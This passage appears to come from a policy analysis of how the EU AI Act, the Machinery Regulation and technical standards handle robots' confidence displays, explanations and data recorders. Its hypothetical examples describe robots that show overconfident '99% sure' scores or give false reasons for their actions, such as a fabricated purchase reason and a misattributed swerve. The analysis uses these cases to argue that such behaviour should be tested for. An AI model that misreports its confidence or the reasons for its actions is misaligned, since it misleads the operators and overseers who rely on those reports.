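*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French body that follows European policy on workplace risks, points out that the effect on machines will depend on the additions the Commission writes. Until those additions apply, a hospital delivery robot has to meet only the requirements already in the Machinery Regulation. A household vacuum robot probably won't have to meet even those, because the regulation excludes most domestic appliances.

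It is also unclear which AI components count as safety components. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people or property. A monitor that halts the bottle robot when its confidence is low clearly qualifies. The VLA that moves the arm is a harder case, because its failure can cause the arm to hit somebody, but according to the amendment's preamble, automation alone is not a safety function.

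The Machinery Regulation requires special assessment procedures for systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Its definitions don't include "self-evolving", so a developer could argue that a network that stops learning before sale isn't covered. If that argument succeeds, the robot may also be exempt from the AI requirements due in 2028, because those apply only to high-risk systems.

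### Accuracy without calibration

*Article 15* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and their instructions to declare that level and the metrics used. The Act does not set a numerical level. *Recital 74* adds only that the level should suit the system's purpose and the state of the art.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to give the accuracy for which the maker has "tested and validated" the system, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. A surgical robot's manual might state, for example, that its software identifies a blood vessel correctly in 97% of cases, but less often during heavy bleeding.

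But that figure describes the product over many cases, not the robot's confidence in the case in front of the surgeon. If a robot is right 90% of the time but displays "99% sure" every time, its maker could still truthfully declare 90% accuracy in the manual. Neither article explicitly requires anyone to check whether the displayed confidence matches the robot's accuracy, though a maker could choose to report a calibration measure as one of its metrics, and an assessor could argue that a misleading display stops people from interpreting the output properly.

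A technical standard could close this gap. The European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still in development before the July amendment, according to a guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also found legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness requirements, so the standard's writers need to clarify robustness as well as accuracy.

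The Machinery Regulation has no general requirement to declare how accurate a robot's judgements are, such as its judgement that a path is clear. It does require makers of loud machines to declare the noise level and to specify "the uncertainties surrounding these values".

### Explanations that operators can understand

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring a robot to explain its actions. Under its ergonomics section, a machine with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must, where relevant, tell operators "what it is going to do and why" in a comprehensible manner.

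A false explanation can be comprehensible, so the household robot that gave a dirty cup as the reason for its purchase would meet the wording of the clause. The regulation also has a broader requirement that errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. An authority could probably rely on this requirement if a screen wrongly showed that the arm was about to go left and a worker stepped into its path as a result. The requirement would be harder to apply to a false reason that only sends an engineer to repair the wrong part.

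The clause also protects only operators, meaning people who install, run, clean, maintain or move the machine, so it doesn't cover a patient who meets the delivery robot in a corridor.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The system's instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", but the article does not apply the word "correct" to the system's explanations. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

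The European Commission's *Article 14* offers a better legal argument for faithful explanations. Makers must enable the people overseeing a system "to correctly interpret" its output and to stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it. An overseer can hardly interpret a robot's movement correctly if the robot gives a false reason for it. But the duty concerns what the overseer is able to do, which is hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses this problem. One direct test would be to stage faults and count how often overseers step in when they should.

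The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that significantly affect them. It covers decisions based on most Annex III systems, so it will rarely concern a robot's movements. If a warehouse robot's software rates the people who work beside it and the employer dismisses someone because of a low rating, that person could demand an explanation from the employer. Someone the robot ran into could not use Article 86, because a collision isn't a decision by the employer.

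The July amendment left Article 86's start date unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

### One level of IEEE 7001, worked through

IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues, who helped to write it, described the draft in *IEEE P7001* (2021). It has separate scales for different audiences, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators, and each scale runs from 0 to 5. For users, the levels are roughly as follows:

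- level 1 is a manual with example situations;
- level 2 adds interactive training;
- level 3 is a brief, immediate explanation of the latest action, on request;
- level 4 is an answer to "What would you do if...?";
- level 5 is a continuous explanation that adapts to the user.

Suppose a hospital orders a delivery robot that meets level 3 for users. The robot turns back from a ward, a porter presses "Why?", and the screen shows "I turned back because the fire door was shut." An assessor can easily confirm that the button works and that the answer is short and prompt. But the robot would also pass that check if it showed this sentence every time it turned back, whatever the reason.

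The draft defines transparency as information that is honest and relevant to the causes of an action, so a false answer shouldn't count. But the level requires a function without setting an error limit or a number of trials. To find out whether the answer is honest, the assessor would have to repeat the trip with the door open and see whether the robot still turns back. Level 4 demands more of the developer but is easier to check, because the assessor can ask what the robot would do if the door were shut, then shut it to test the answer.

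### Aircraft and cars

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most relevant guidance on both confidence and explanations. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA asks applicants to ensure that explanations are valid and to indicate to users how reliable an output is, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty, but the paper doesn't set a maximum calibration error. In November 2025, EASA followed it with a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07. The July amendment also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules.

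The main standards for road vehicles cover the vehicle's safety, not what it reports about itself. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even when nothing has broken, for example because the software misjudges a scene, as in Tempe and San Francisco. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety risks from AI components. ISO sells the full texts, and its public summaries don't mention a calibration limit or a duty to explain individual manoeuvres. A developer could still use calibration results as evidence under either document.

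UL 4600 requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to present a safety case, which is a type of assurance case. The standard also requires indicators that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold once the vehicle is in use, though it sets no pass marks for performance. A good indicator would be the failure rate among decisions the vehicle was "99% sure" about. Engineers write the safety case to explain why the vehicle as a whole is safe, so it can be sound even if the car's screen gives false reasons for braking.

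### Checking an explanation after an accident

A data recorder lets investigators check a robot's explanation against what the robot detected and did. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would store sensor readings and relevant internal data. Winfield and colleagues later drafted an open standard for such recorders in social robots.

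Suppose a delivery robot swerves into a visitor, and its screen shows "turning left, bed ahead". Stored camera images would show whether there was a bed. The log might show that the software detected the bed half a second after it chose to turn, in which case the bed wasn't the reason. If the recorder also kept the software version and any random numbers the software used, investigators could rerun it on the same images with the bed erased and see whether it still chose to turn. This would be especially useful for a VLA, which has no separate planning log.

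Recording only the robot's own explanations would be of little use, since investigators would then be checking the text against itself.

The Machinery Regulation similarly requires that, in autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, software-based safety systems allow the recording of data on their "safety related decision-making process". The data must remain available for one year, but "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This clause gives an injured visitor or an independent researcher no right to the data. It also doesn't specify the data in enough detail to guarantee that a replay is possible.

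Recorders in cars log less. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a log of events such as switching the system on, asking the driver to take over, and starting an emergency manoeuvre. This log can show whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the car braked. EASA's guidance is broader and calls for the data needed to explain a system's behaviour after a flight.

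### Should the law set numerical limits?

Without binding limits, "appropriate" accuracy largely means whatever the maker can defend. One company may report task success and another the share of correctly labelled objects, and a hospital can't compare the two figures. A maker also has little reason to fix an overconfident display if no one has to measure overconfidence. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC similarly argues that people need an enforceable right to explanations so they can detect errors and challenge unfair outcomes.

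The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles also mention an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death, or nearly three and a half years for 1,000 cars driving day and night. Because nobody can test the limit before approval, it may give false reassurance.

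Legal limits on calibration and the faithfulness of explanations would be premature for other reasons. A robot could meet a limit on ECE alone with uninformative confidence scores, and the right limit depends on the harm a failure would cause. Researchers don't yet agree on how to test whether an explanation is faithful, and three groups reached different conclusions about the same driving model.

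Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendment mainly provided more time. New limits would add to that burden.

These are good objections to a single limit for all robots, but they don't justify leaving calibration unmeasured. Regulators could follow the noise rules and require makers to declare how often a robot fails when it reports high confidence, along with the number of trials, the conditions, the software version and the statistical uncertainty. Standards for particular machines could then add limits where the likely harm is well understood. Standards could already limit false claims about the surroundings in a robot's explanations, because evaluators can check those claims against video. A pass mark for faithfulness should wait until there is an agreed way to test it.

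| Instrument | Confidence or accuracy statement? | Explanation? | Must it be correct and tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Tested accuracy, declared in the instructions | Output must be interpretable; explanation features described "where applicable" | Accuracy is tested, with no fixed limit; no explicit test of calibration or faithfulness |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, for certain decisions about people | "Clear and meaningful"; no test specified |
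| Machinery Regulation, before the AI additions | Not for the robot's judgements | Planned actions and reasons, to operators, where relevant | "Comprehensible"; no test of faithfulness |
| IEEE 7001-2021 (voluntary) | Not its main subject | Yes, depending on the level | Honest by definition; no error limit |
| EASA's 2024 guidance | Indication of reliability | Yes, where users need it | Explanations should be valid; no calibration limit |
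| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | None in the public summaries | None in the public summaries | Safety evidence for the vehicle or its AI |
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Indicators chosen by the developer | A safety case for the whole vehicle | Evidence required; no pass marks |
| Ethical black box (proposal) | No | Data for checking one afterwards | Allows a check after an accident |
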